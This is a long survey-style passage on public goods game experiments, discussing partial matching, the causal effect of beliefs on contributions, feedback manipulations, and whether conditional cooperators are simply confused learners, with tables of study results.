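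Free riders can also cause a decline without any partial matching. Suppose a group has one free rider and three perfect matchers, who each start by contributing 8 tokens. Each matcher sees the others contribute 8, 8 and 0, and contributes the average of 5.3 in the next round. After that the matchers contribute 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6. This is the familiar explanation that cooperators become disappointed. It is possible in principle, but it can't be the main explanation in Zurich, where only 13 of the 140 students were perfect matchers.

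Other evidence suggests that free riders, or at least differences between people, play a larger role in the decline. Andreozzi and colleagues point to experiments that grouped the less selfish players together, and cooperation in those groups stayed high throughout. If partial matching alone were enough to cause the decline, their contributions should have fallen too. Sorting may select people who match almost fully, or people may match more closely when they know they are among cooperators.

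Smith found that average contributions fall more in the next round when a group's members contribute very different amounts. In his data, where each player had 10 lab dollars, each extra lab dollar in the standard deviation of a group's contributions was associated with an extra fall of 0.14 lab dollars in its average. He found the same relationship in several older datasets, including Fischbacher and Gächter's. This is probably because people who contributed more than their group's average tend to cut back, while those who contributed less tend to stay where they are, an asymmetry earlier researchers had noticed. In later simulations, reported in *Contribution Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Contributions* (2015), Smith found that differences in what people are willing to contribute explain this pattern better than differences in what they expect others to contribute.

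Fischbacher and Gächter had found that differences between people hardly affect the decline in contributions until the last few rounds, when contributions in simulations with identical players level off too early. This is compatible with Smith's result, because Fischbacher and Gächter asked whether average contributions across all groups would fall if everyone were the same, while Smith asked which groups' contributions would fall the most in the next round.

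The partial-matching account also implies that contributions should not fall in groups whose members match each other fully. The Honduran villagers who split into lasting high and low paths provide an approximate test. Papamichalis and colleagues estimated that when the other members of a group contributed one lempira more in one round, a villager contributed about one lempira more in the next. A response of that size would keep a group's contributions near their starting level, whether high or low. This is roughly what happened, although falls outnumbered rises. But because the groups were fixed, some villagers may have matched others to protect their future earnings.

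Contributions barely fell in the 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas when the marginal return was 0.75, which is harder to explain. Gächter and Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs*, found a similar mix of types at marginal returns of 0.4 and 0.8, and attribute most of the difference in contributions between their games to people's beliefs. This helps to explain why people contribute more when the return is high, but not why their contributions stay high, because people who match only partly should pull the average down at any return. Conditional cooperators may match more closely when contributing costs them less.

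### Taking away the feedback

If contributions fall because people respond to what others have contributed, they shouldn't fall when people can't see those contributions. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues tested this in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation* (2009) with 36 people in Bari, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of three with a marginal return of 0.5. Half learned their partners' total contribution and their own earnings after every round, while the other half learned nothing until the end. Everyone guessed their partners' total contribution in each round, and accurate guesses earned more money.

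| | Contribution in round 1 | Average contribution, all rounds | Average guess about partners, all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 35% | 24% | 33% |
| Without feedback | 39% | 41% | 51% |

Contributions, measured as a percentage of the endowment, fell by about two percentage points a round with feedback and showed no significant decline without it.

This counts against two other explanations. One is that selfish players contribute early on to keep their partners cooperating. Without feedback, a contribution can't influence anyone, so selfish players should have contributed nothing, yet people without feedback contributed more than people with it. The other is that people work out the selfish strategy just by thinking about the game longer. But the players without feedback had ten rounds to think and didn't contribute less at the end.

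People in Bari only partly matched others' contributions, as people in Zurich did. In each condition, with and without feedback, only three of the 18 people contributed more on average than they expected from their partners. With feedback, average contributions were 8 percentage points below the average guess about partners' contributions, and without it they were 10 points below. When people with feedback expected one more unit from each partner, they contributed about 0.67 units more.

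The players also expected their partners to contribute more than the partners did, and this error didn't shrink over the ten rounds. Neugebauer and colleagues think contributions would have fallen faster if players' expectations had been accurate. That agrees with the Zurich simulations, in which contributions fall fastest when players expect others to contribute what they did in the previous round.

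The experiment was small, however. The 18 people with feedback formed only six groups, and the difference in contributions between the two conditions is only just significant at the 5 percent level. Players without feedback also saw neither what others contributed nor what they earned themselves, so the design can't separate the effects of the two. If people were learning from their earnings that contributing loses money, which is how Burton-Chellew and West explain the decline, hiding the results would have stopped that learning too.

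### Does willingness to match weaken with experience?

In their simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter assume that each person keeps the same contribution schedule for all ten rounds. But many players in Andreozzi and colleagues' Trento study changed theirs, mainly from matching others' contributions exactly to contributing nothing, whatever others gave.

Falling expectations only partly explain the decline. Andreozzi and colleagues asked players in every round what they expected from their partners. The odds that a player would give a conditionally cooperative schedule fell by about a fifth each round. After controlling for expectations, they still fell by about a sixth, so beliefs account for only a modest part of the change. With the same control, the odds of an all-zero schedule rose by about a fifth each round.

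Andreozzi and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Players may reciprocate other people's intentions as well as their actions. Someone who discovers that some partners would betray a cooperator may decide to stop cooperating with anyone.
- Selfish players may learn from experience that matching a generous partner costs them money and gains them nothing.
- Players may cooperate early to protect a reputation and stop as the end approaches. Even with random partners there is some chance of meeting the same person twice, or someone who has played with them.

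Andreozzi and colleagues tested whether disappointment with others explains the change by giving players different information. Whenever they moved first, about half the players saw their partner's whole schedule, while the rest saw only the response to their own transfer. If seeing bad intentions made people less cooperative, the players with more information should have changed faster, but both groups changed at about the same rate. Andreozzi and colleagues take this to suggest that learning matters more than disappointment, though they expect several causes. The experiment can't separate learning from reputation, because both predict fewer cooperative schedules as the rounds go by.

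The perfect matchers who switched had at first given answers that looked like clear reciprocity. If they switched because they came to understand the game better, a researcher can't find the confused players just by looking for messy schedules.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why experience changed schedules in Trento but not in Zurich. The Zurich students filled in the form once, and half of them did so before they had played. The Trento players filled it in ten times and saw what happened after each round, which gave them more reason to reconsider. They also lost more by giving, because a transferred token returned nothing to them, while a Zurich student got back 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. And the Trento players had only three possible transfers, so a small drop in willingness to give might have moved someone from 50 tokens to 0.

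The Zurich comparison is also weaker than it seems, because it compares different people. About a fifth of the students who filled in their schedules before playing were free-rider types, compared with about a quarter of those who filled them in afterwards. That difference could easily be chance, but about 70 people in each group may also be too few to detect a real change of that size.

There are signs of weakening within the ten Zurich rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the contribution rule separately for the two halves of the game, leaving out the students who fitted no type. The weight on the schedule rose from 0.385 to 0.614, while the weight on the belief fell from 0.582 to 0.376. Someone with the average schedule who expects 8 tokens from the others would therefore contribute 6.1 in the early rounds and 5.6 in the later ones. People seem to have started by giving more than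 their schedules specified and then moved back towards them. But the effect is small compared with the whole decline, and the round number has no significant effect on contributions once the rule includes beliefs and schedules.

Smith (2012), in *Comment on social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, reanalysed the same data and found another source of decline. People only partly matched both their own previous contributions and those of others. A person who contributed 10 tokens last time would tend to give less than 10 even if nobody else had changed. This could reflect learning, fading enthusiasm, or a gradual return to what the person had wanted to do all along. Fischbacher and Gächter had tried a similar statistical method and rejected it, because the data violated one of its assumptions and simulations based on its estimates could not reproduce the decline.

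Partial matching and weakening willingness to match can both lower contributions. If people match only partly, contributions start to fall as soon as players see the first result, even if no one's willingness changes. Weakening willingness makes contributions fall further, and they can keep falling after the point where they would have levelled off under fixed schedules. The Zurich evidence suggests that partial matching accounts for most of the decline in the standard game, but the Trento evidence is a good reason not to assume that a schedule from before the first round still describes the person in the tenth.

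Individuals can change a lot in both directions even when the average moves smoothly. Andreozzi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Laurent Muller and colleagues, who collected schedules in each of five rounds. The share of each type stayed fairly stable, but almost two thirds of the participants changed type at least once.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how contributions changed over time in 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped players whose contributions followed similar patterns, even if the rises and falls came in different rounds. About 21 percent were "Switchers", who went back and forth between cooperating and defecting instead of declining steadily towards zero. They argue that differences in social preferences can explain what people contribute in the first round but not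 how much they change course later. But their analysis uses only what each player and the rest of the group contributed. A player who stops contributing and then starts again may have become less and then more willing to cooperate, or may have been equally willing throughout but changed their mind about what the others would do.

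## Do expectations about others cause people to contribute?

People who expect more from others usually contribute more themselves. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) ran one-shot games with British adults and Austrian students and asked each player to guess the others' average contribution. Players contributed 0.63 to 1.03 tokens more for each extra token they expected, depending on the sample. This looks like conditional cooperation, in which people form an expectation and then respond to it.

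But players' decisions could also influence their expectations. A player who has already decided to keep everything may therefore expect others to do the same. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to behave as we do. If it explains most of the correlation, we can learn little from a free rider's low guess about why they contributed nothing, since they may be pessimistic only because they are unwilling to contribute.

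### Why the correlation isn't enough

Suppose one player always contributes 15 of 20 tokens and another always contributes 3, and neither cares what anyone else does. Both draw on their own choice when guessing what others will contribute, so the first expects an average of 12 tokens and the second expects 6. A researcher comparing them will find that the player who expects 6 tokens more also contributes 12 more, even though changing either player's expectation would not change what they give.

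Despite its name, the false consensus effect isn't always a mistake. In a game where people either cooperate or defect, a player who has no idea how many people cooperate might consider every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Her own choice is one observation from that population, so she should expect two thirds of people to cooperate if she does, and one third if she doesn't. Beliefs and choices would therefore be correlated even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

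A third factor might also drive both people's contributions and their expectations about others. Smith suggests that people who care about following social norms may contribute more and also assume that others will.

Contribution schedules avoid these problems. But Levati and Zultan (2009) object in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism* that asking people for conditional answers is practically a recommendation to give them. If they are right, schedules alone can't show whether expectations cause people to contribute, and we need evidence from games in which people form their own expectations or see what others actually contribute.

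### Estimates from repeated games

Smith (2012), in *Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions in repeated public good games*, used an instrumental variable, which changes a player's belief but affects the contribution only through that belief. Smith found that beliefs do affect contributions, but the estimated effect was only about half as large as in an ordinary regression.

Smith's 2014 paper on contributions and beliefs, which uses the same 64 people and 20 rounds, estimates both how beliefs affect contributions and how contributions affect beliefs. To estimate the effect of beliefs, he used what the others had contributed in the previous round and what the player had expected them to contribute as instruments. He predicted each player's current belief from these, then related contributions to the predicted belief instead of the stated one. A player's current choice can't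 have influenced the previous round, so players who project that choice onto others shouldn't inflate the estimate. To estimate the effect of contributions on beliefs, he used the player's own previous contribution as the instrument.

| Effect of one extra lab dollar | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of belief on contribution | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Of contribution on belief | 0.18 | 0.15 |

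A player who comes to expect one more lab dollar from the others contributes about 39 cents more. Raising her own contribution from 3 to 5 lab dollars leads her to expect about 30 cents more from them. The second estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 0.08.

This is compatible with Smith's other finding that past beliefs don't help predict contributions. He estimates that only 0.18 of a player's belief carries over into the next round. A belief that was one dollar higher in the previous round should therefore raise the current contribution by about 0.18 × 0.39, or 7 cents, and the test was too imprecise to detect such a small effect.

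In the Zurich experiment, the average contribution schedule rises by 0.425 tokens for each token that the others contribute, which is close to Smith's 0.39. During the ten rounds, however, contributions rose by about 0.77 tokens for each additional token that people expected the others to contribute, counting both the direct effect of beliefs and their effect through the schedule. Smith's ordinary regression gives the same figure, but the match is partly luck, since the games had different payoffs and Smith's regression also includes each player's previous contribution. Still, two different methods put the causal effect at around 0.4. Part of the stronger relationship in the Zurich rounds may come from people projecting their own choices onto others.

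Smith's method depends on the previous round affecting contributions only through beliefs, which is doubtful. Someone who has just seen the others give little may cut her contribution out of resentment, even if she expects them to give more next time. The estimate would then include the effect of her resentment as well as that of her expectations. Smith's statistical checks found no problem with the instruments, but those checks compare the two instruments with each other and can miss a fault that both share.

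### How researchers measure beliefs

Researchers reward accurate guesses in different ways. Struwe and colleagues divided £1.50 (or €1.50 in Austria) by the distance between the guess and the true average and paid the result, up to £1.50, so a guess three units off earned 50 pence. De Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny (2016), in *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods*, paid a 20-cent bonus for a correct guess, partly because online workers had to grasp the rule quickly.

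A payment that depends on an exact guess rewards people for naming the most likely outcome, which may be far from the average they expect. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the others will contribute 10 tokens on average and a 40 percent chance that they will contribute nothing. Guessing 10 gives her the best chance of a bonus, but the average she expects is 6. If she then contributes 6, she appears to give less than she expects from others, even though she is matching her expectation.

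Asking people about their beliefs may also change what they contribute. De Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier research on linear games in which players contributed less when they had to state their beliefs first, possibly because the question made them think more strategically. Struwe and colleagues checked whether the order mattered in a game played only once. They asked 236 people to contribute before guessing what others would do, and found no systematic difference.

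In a 2014 paper, Smith reanalysed a ten-round experiment in which Gächter and Renner paid some groups for accurate guesses about others' contributions, asked other groups to guess without pay, and did not ask the rest to guess. The estimated relationships between beliefs and contributions were broadly similar with and without payment. These estimates were less reliable than those from his own data, because the game had half as many rounds.

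The layout of the questions may matter more. Smith's players stated their belief and chose their contribution on the same screen. De Oliveira and colleagues, who asked for beliefs first, suggest that a shared screen may encourage people to make the two answers consistent. This could explain why Smith found a large gap between the correlation and the causal effect, while De Oliveira and colleagues found none.

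### Changing what people expect

The most direct test is to change people's expectations at random and see whether their contributions change too. *Who Cooperates* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2017) did this in a four-country survey of 8,500 people. Randomly chosen groups that were led to expect more cooperation contributed more. Bechtel and Scheve also classed almost half of the population as conditional cooperators, based on respondents' contribution schedules. These conditional cooperators were richer, younger and more educated on average than other people.

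This is better evidence than a correlation, because a respondent's own generosity can't determine their group. It also comes from a linear game, which rules out well-informed self-interest as an explanation. But whatever raises people's expectations might also make contributing seem more normal or more proper. As de Oliveira and colleagues point out, Bechtel and Scheve had only one instrument, so they couldn't run the usual statistical test of whether their treatment affected contributions other than through expectations.

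De Oliveira and colleagues designed an experiment with two instruments. They recruited American online workers for a threshold game and kept 1,447 after screening out automated players and people who repeatedly failed a quiz. Each member of a four-person group had 10 cents, and every member received 20 cents if the group contributed at least 20 cents. Before stating their beliefs, many of the workers saw the contributions of ten earlier participants. The researchers drew some of these sets at random and picked others to average 2 or 8 cents. They told the workers, truthfully, that none of the ten would be in their group.

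The instruments were the average and the spread of the ten contributions. The more the amounts varied, the less precisely a worker could tell what to expect, which left more room for the worker's own optimism or pessimism. De Oliveira and colleagues found no evidence that people's choices shaped their beliefs, or that some other factor drove both. Among workers who made two decisions, one before and one after seeing the information, each extra cent they expected others to contribute raised their second contribution by about 0.45 cents.

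As in other threshold games, self-interest may explain some of that effect when the other three are likely to contribute between 10 and 19 cents in total. But it can't explain a steady rise, because a selfish worker who was sure the others would average either 2 or 8 cents would contribute nothing. At 2 cents each, the worker couldn't bring the total up to the threshold, and at 8 cents each, the others would reach it without help.

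Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2012), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, studied a game in which one player sends money to another, who can return some of it, rather than a public goods game. They randomly varied the amounts returned and used this variation as an instrument for senders' expectations. The estimated causal effect of expectations on the amount sent was slightly smaller than the ordinary correlation, but the difference wasn't significant. De Oliveira and colleagues put the effect in that game at 0.54 to 0.56, compared with 0.45 to 0.57 in Smith's 2012 paper, depending on the model.

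In all three experiments, people changed their contributions by roughly half of any change in what they expected others to contribute. Smith's data suggest that about half of the ordinary correlation between expectations and contributions is not causal, while the other two experiments suggest that little or none of it is misleading.

The same instrumental-variable estimates help interpret experiments that change several things at once. In *The role of personality beliefs and "small talk" in strategic behaviour*, people who made small talk expected their partner to contribute 13 experimental pounds, compared with 10.3 in the control group. They contributed 12.6 themselves, compared with 9.8. If small talk worked only by raising expectations, people must have given about one pound more for each extra pound they expected. That is about twice the effect in the instrumental-variable studies, so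 small talk probably also changed something else, such as how much people liked their partner.

Struwe and colleagues doubled the marginal return from 0.4 to 0.8 in their one-shot games, which should have raised expectations because it makes contributing cheaper and much better for the group. But people expected others to contribute about as much as before, and contributed about the same themselves. Gächter and Fages, by contrast, traced most of the extra giving at the higher return to beliefs. Together, these results suggest that a higher return raises contributions mainly when people think others will respond to it.

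### Watching others contribute

People don't need to guess what others are contributing if they can see it. Levati and Zultan had 144 students in Jena play four rounds in fixed groups of four with a marginal return of 0.5. Two members of each group started each round with 15 units of experimental money and the other two with 5. A round lasted three minutes, and players contributed one unit at a time and couldn't take any back. Half of the groups saw every contribution as it happened, while the rest learned what the others had given only when the round ended.

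| | Live information | Information at the end of the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average group contribution, out of 40 | 24.9 | 19.8 |
| Players contributing nothing | 3% | 15% |
| Share given by richer players | 57% | 41% |
| Share given by poorer players | 77% | 74% |

Most of the increase came from the richer players. Poorer players were already contributing about three quarters of their money and barely changed.

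The order of the clicks shows whether people were waiting for each other. Levati and Zultan counted how many group members contributed between one of a player's clicks and the next, including the player. The count is 1 if nobody else contributed in between and 4 if everyone did. It averaged 2.3 with live information and 1.6 without it among poorer players, and 1.9 and 1.5 among richer players. They also compared the real sequences with simulations that put the same clicks in random order, and concluded that people were cooperating conditionally. This behaviour was stable over the four rounds, even though total contributions fell.

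No form prompted the students to give conditional answers, so the experiment avoids Levati and Zultan's own objection to schedules. But live information also gives selfish players a reason to contribute. Each unit costs its contributor a net half unit, and each further unit it prompts from someone else returns half a unit, so a player who prompts two more contributions makes a profit. Richer players made the first contribution in 50 of 72 rounds with live information, compared with 29 of 72 without it, and some may have been trying to get the others started. This strategic motive can't explain all the giving, because the last contribution always loses money for the person who makes it. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to each other's contributions, but it can't show how much of the extra giving was strategic.

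### Telling donors how many others give

Outside the laboratory, researchers have changed expectations by telling potential donors about other donors. Every student at the University of Zurich decides each semester whether to contribute to two social funds. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) told 2,500 randomly selected students how other students had behaved. Some learned that a high percentage had contributed.

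Frey and Meier found that the more others cooperated, the more inclined students were to contribute. People who care only about how much money the funds receive should do the opposite, giving less when they hear that many others are giving, because the funds need their money less. When Frey and Meier grouped students by whether they had given in the past, some groups responded to the information and others didn't. Students with a firm habit of giving, or of not giving, may pay little attention to what the average student does.

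The way researchers present the information also matters. Meier (2006), in *Does framing matter for conditional cooperation*, told one group how many others had contributed and another group the equivalent number who had not. Both groups cooperated conditionally, but their behavior was less closely tied to that of others when the message was about people who hadn't contributed. The two messages contain the same information, so someone who works through the figures should form the same belief from either. The difference in response suggests that such messages do more than correct people's expectations, and may also draw attention to an example worth following.

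Drouvelis and Marx (2022) cite more than a dozen studies, many of them about charitable giving, in which people gave more after hearing that others had given a lot. They note that such information could change either what people believe about others or how much they want to match them. They also warn that averages can hide effects if donors start with different beliefs. If a charity announces that 60 percent of people donate, someone who had assumed 40 percent may become more willing to give, while someone who had assumed 80 percent may become less willing. With equal numbers of each, the announcement may appear to have no effect even though everyone responded to it. To distinguish this from indifference, researchers have to ask people what they believed beforehand.

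### When people can leave the group

People can also become more optimistic when the rules change who is in their group. *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration when groups form flexibly* (Mori, Hanaki and Kameda, 2024) reports a test of this with 191 people playing a threshold game. Each member of a group of five had 10 points to contribute or keep. If enough members contributed, everyone in the group gained 30 points; otherwise, the contributors lost their points. In half of the conditions, people could instead leave before the groups formed and finish with a guaranteed 20 points.

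Everyone played with and without the option to leave at three thresholds, with no feedback until the end. In each condition, they first estimated how likely others were to choose each action, then made their own choice. Mori and colleagues paid them for both the estimates and the choices. Cooperation within groups was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people could leave.

Some of this increase came from pessimists leaving, since people who expected little cooperation were more likely to defect when they had to stay and more likely to leave when they could. The rest came from people who stayed and switched from defecting to cooperating. The part due to departures is the total increase minus the change among those who stayed.

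| Contributors needed | Total rise in cooperation | Rise among those who stayed | Rise due to others leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | 16 points | 8 points (not significant) | 8 points |
| 4 of 5 | 22 points | 9 points | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 21 points | 14 points | 7 points |

Members have good reason to be more optimistic about each other when all five must contribute. A member who stays and defects makes the group fail and earns 10 points, when leaving would have earned 20. Someone who wants more money therefore has no reason to join and defect, so members can expect one another to cooperate. People who switched to cooperating tended to become more optimistic at the same time.

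The experiment shows that an option to leave increases cooperation within groups. It is weaker evidence that optimism causes people to cooperate, because Mori and colleagues varied the option, not the beliefs. One reason to think beliefs play a causal role is that the option doesn't change what cooperating or defecting pays inside a group, given what the others do. A selfish person who stays therefore has no reason to switch unless their expectations change. But people may also feel more committed to a group they chose to join, decide to cooperate for that reason, and then assume that the others feel the same, which would be the false consensus effect again.

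The comparison among people who stayed has another weakness. A person's optimism may vary slightly and randomly between conditions, and people who happen to feel optimistic when they can leave are more likely to stay. Their beliefs would then be higher in that condition even if the option to leave had no effect on beliefs. Since this was a threshold game, even a real effect of beliefs on contributions could come from self-interest as well as from a wish to match others.

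The benefit also depends on leavers having no further effect on the group. Mori and colleagues contrast their game with one by Gross and De Dreu, in which villagers could build a dam for everyone or protect only their own house. Villagers who protected themselves left fewer people to contribute to the shared dam, and the private option made the group more likely to fail. In another experiment, Mori and colleagues counted each person who left as half a defector when determining whether a group succeeded. The share who left rose from 29 to 66 percent, and people became less optimistic about cooperation.

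## Are conditional cooperators confused about the game?

People may also match others' contributions because they wrongly think it makes them money. Burton-Chellew and West argue that most players are "confused learners" who want money, start out uncertain or mistaken about how to earn it, and contribute less as they find out.

If they are right, free riders and conditional cooperators are equally selfish, and they behave differently because free riders understand the game and conditional cooperators don't yet.

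### How confusion could produce the same results

The idea that confusion explains some contributions is almost as old as the game. Houser and Kurzban (2002) contrasted confusion with social motives such as altruism and reciprocity in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, and wrote that researchers still poorly understood how much each contributes to giving. Burton-Chellew and West report that early estimates of the share of confused participants were around half, while later estimates based on contribution schedules were only 4 to 10 percent.

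Confusion can explain the high first contributions, as Ledyard suggested, and the later decline, if people learn by trial and error. It can also explain why people match others' contributions, if they mistake the linear game for a threshold game, in which even a selfish person should consider what others give. The mistake would be understandable, since threshold problems may be more common in daily life.

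This trial and error is called payoff-based learning. Researchers who tested it explain on PsyPost, a psychology news site, that their rule had players keep changing their contributions in the same direction if their own earnings had risen, and reverse direction if their earnings had fallen. The rule helped explain people's decisions in all three versions of the game they studied. A rule in which players judged success by how much the others earned did not explain decisions in any version.

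Researchers can't easily tell such a learner from a conditional cooperator in an ordinary experiment, because players earn more when others contribute more. Suppose a player in the standard game raises her contribution from 5 tokens to 10 while the other three raise their total from 20 to 35. Her earnings rise from 25 points to 28, although contributing the extra five tokens loses her 3 points. She will contribute more next time if she credits the gain to her own contribution, but also if she wants to match the others.

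### Playing with computers

Researchers can remove any concern for the other players by replacing them with computers, which gain nothing from contributions. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) did this with 72 people and found the same types of player as in games between people. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that about half were conditional cooperators. An earlier experiment by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler with 40 people found a similar proportion.

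Participants in both experiments had answered the usual control questions about the payoffs. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West then tested whether they knew how to maximise their income. Some did not, even though they had answered the control questions correctly. Those who misunderstood cooperated more, and conditional cooperators misunderstood more often than free-rider types did.

Those experiments were small, and neither had the same people fill in schedules for both human and computer partners. Burton-Chellew, D’Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill in one for each. They told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that only the participant's own earnings were at stake.

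| | Human partners | Computer partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-rider types | 10% | 17% |
| Others | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution across the schedule | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

A person who understands the game and wants to treat others fairly should match other people's contributions and contribute nothing when playing with computers. Only 7 percent of participants did that. Another 9 percent contributed nothing in either case, and 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both people and computers.

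The 7 percent is a strict measure, though, because someone who matches people exactly but raises their contribution to computers by only a token or two still counts as cooperating conditionally with both. Only 24 percent of those who gave anything to people gave exactly the same 21 answers for computers as for people, so most treated the two differently, if only a little.

The order of the forms might also matter, since someone who has just filled in a schedule for people may repeat it for computers. Looking only at the first form each person completed avoids this problem. Of those who started with people, 74 percent were conditional cooperators, compared with 73 percent of those who started with computers. Average contributions were somewhat higher to people (7.1 tokens) than to computers (6.0 tokens).

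Some participants saw a form that already had numbers in it. When playing with computers, 30 percent were free-rider types if every row started at zero, but only one person out of 64 was if every row started at 20. Changing the numbers was free and took little effort, so people who knew what they wanted should have ended up with similar schedules either way. The difference suggests that many had no firm idea of what to contribute.

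### Do people learn from their earnings?

If people learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when their earnings depend mostly on what they do themselves. Burton-Chellew and West measure this with a quantity they call influence. With r for the marginal return and N for the number of players, it is

influence = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r × (N − 1)].

The numerator is the share of their endowment that a player loses by contributing all of it. The denominator adds to this the most that the player could receive from the others' contributions, also as a share of the endowment. In the standard game, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33 percent. With twelve players and the same marginal return, it is only 12 percent, because the others' choices can affect the player's payoff much more than the player's own choice can.

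To study learning on its own, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people in Oxford put virtual coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds. The instructions described the box as a mathematical function with an element of chance, but the participants were actually playing a public goods game with each other. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five mentioned anything social, and more than half wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

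| Players | Marginal return | Influence | Contributions in the black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just above 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just above 50% |

The fall in the first row must come from learning, because players who can't know that other people are involved can't be disappointed in them. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned even when the other players were computers choosing at random. It also reports some learning in groups of 12 and at a marginal return of 0.8, so low influence probably slows learning rather than preventing it.

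Burton-Chellew and West then looked for the same pattern in their collection of 237 games, where participants knew they were playing with others. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and at lower marginal returns, and influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and marginal return did separately.

This helps account for the results of the 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, which were hard to explain by partial matching alone. In a group of four, influence would be 44 percent at the marginal return of 0.3, where contributions fell steeply, and 10 percent at 0.75, where they hardly fell. Players at the higher return would have found it much harder to discover that contributing cost them money.

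Influence mattered less, and contributions generally fell faster, in games where players also saw what each member of their group had earned. Within any round, whoever contributes less earns more, so players can learn this from others' earnings without trial and error. Someone who already understood the payoffs would have gained nothing from seeing those earnings.

Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games, with 255 participants, in which the marginal return was above 1. Selfish and altruistic players should both contribute everything in such games, but people began by contributing only 66 percent on average. Their contributions tended to rise more where influence was higher. Some may have held back out of spite, but altruism can't explain the low contributions.

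The comparison of the 237 games is less decisive than the black box. Influence always falls when the group gets larger or the marginal return rises. But these changes also make each contributed token worth more to the group, which gives an altruistic player a good reason to keep contributing. Burton-Chellew and West tried several formulas for such players and found that none predicted the decline as well as influence did. However, they assumed that the mix of types is the same at every group size and return. In Baader and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated more when it cost them less, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

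### Hiding earnings, or hiding contributions

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two kinds of feedback in a standard game. They had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Depending on their group, players saw their own earnings after each round, what the group had contributed, both, or neither.

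| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Contributions only | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings only | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster when players saw only their earnings than when they saw only contributions.

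Players who see their earnings can work out what the others gave. Someone who contributed 5 tokens and earned 23 points can calculate that the other three contributed 15 in total. A conditional cooperator in the earnings-only groups could therefore still respond to the others. But contributions fell more slowly among players who saw the others' contributions directly.

The comparison between the second and fourth rows is even stronger evidence. Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster when the screen displayed players' own earnings. This should change nothing for players who understand the game and see what everyone contributed, because they can calculate their earnings themselves. Perhaps some players understood the payoffs but thought more about money when the screen kept showing it. Even so, an account based only on beliefs and a fixed willingness to match doesn't predict the difference.

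Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that seeing others' contributions had a negligible effect, but their data don't establish that. Contributions fell about 0.9 points a round faster in groups shown only others' contributions than in groups with no feedback. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster, so the effect could be sizeable. Contributions in the contributions-only groups also fell from 47 to 29 percent over the nine rounds, which is more than half of the usual decline, even though players couldn't see their earnings.

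Everyone also played one round with computers that contributed at random before these nine rounds, and another afterwards. In the first, 82 percent of people contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment. In the second, the average had fallen to between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the feedback people had received in between, and it fell most for those who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human partners is no reason to give less to a computer, so at least some people had learned about the payoffs.

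At the end of their study, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what others contribute. The correct answer is no, but only 25 percent of participants chose it. Fifty-three percent said yes, 19 percent said sometimes, and 3 percent said they didn't know.

People who got this wrong were more likely to give to computers, but many who got it right did so too.

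| Answer to the question | Gave to computers before the nine rounds | Gave to computers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct (153 people) | 69% | 49% |
| Not correct (463 people) | 86% | 77% |

The confusion account does not easily explain the first row, where half of the people who seem to understand the game still give to a computer. They may have guessed the right answer, or understood the principle without applying it, but confusion may not be the only reason they give.

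Of the 568 people asked what had motivated them when playing with human partners, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 6 percent chose earning more than others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin regard this as a lower bound on selfishness, since people are reluctant to admit to it. But 40 percent chose either avoiding unequal outcomes or helping the group at their own expense, which would be a large minority even if some of them overstated their concern for others.

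### Telling people which choice pays most

If people contribute because they don't know that contributing loses money, telling them should stop them. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested this with 93 undergraduates in Munich, who played in groups of three with a marginal return of 0.5. About half read in an extra paragraph that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. They also read a warning that someone who contributes more than the others ends up with less than they do.

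| | Told the best strategies (45 people) | Standard instructions (48 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 67% | 60% |
| Free-rider types | 18% | 13% |
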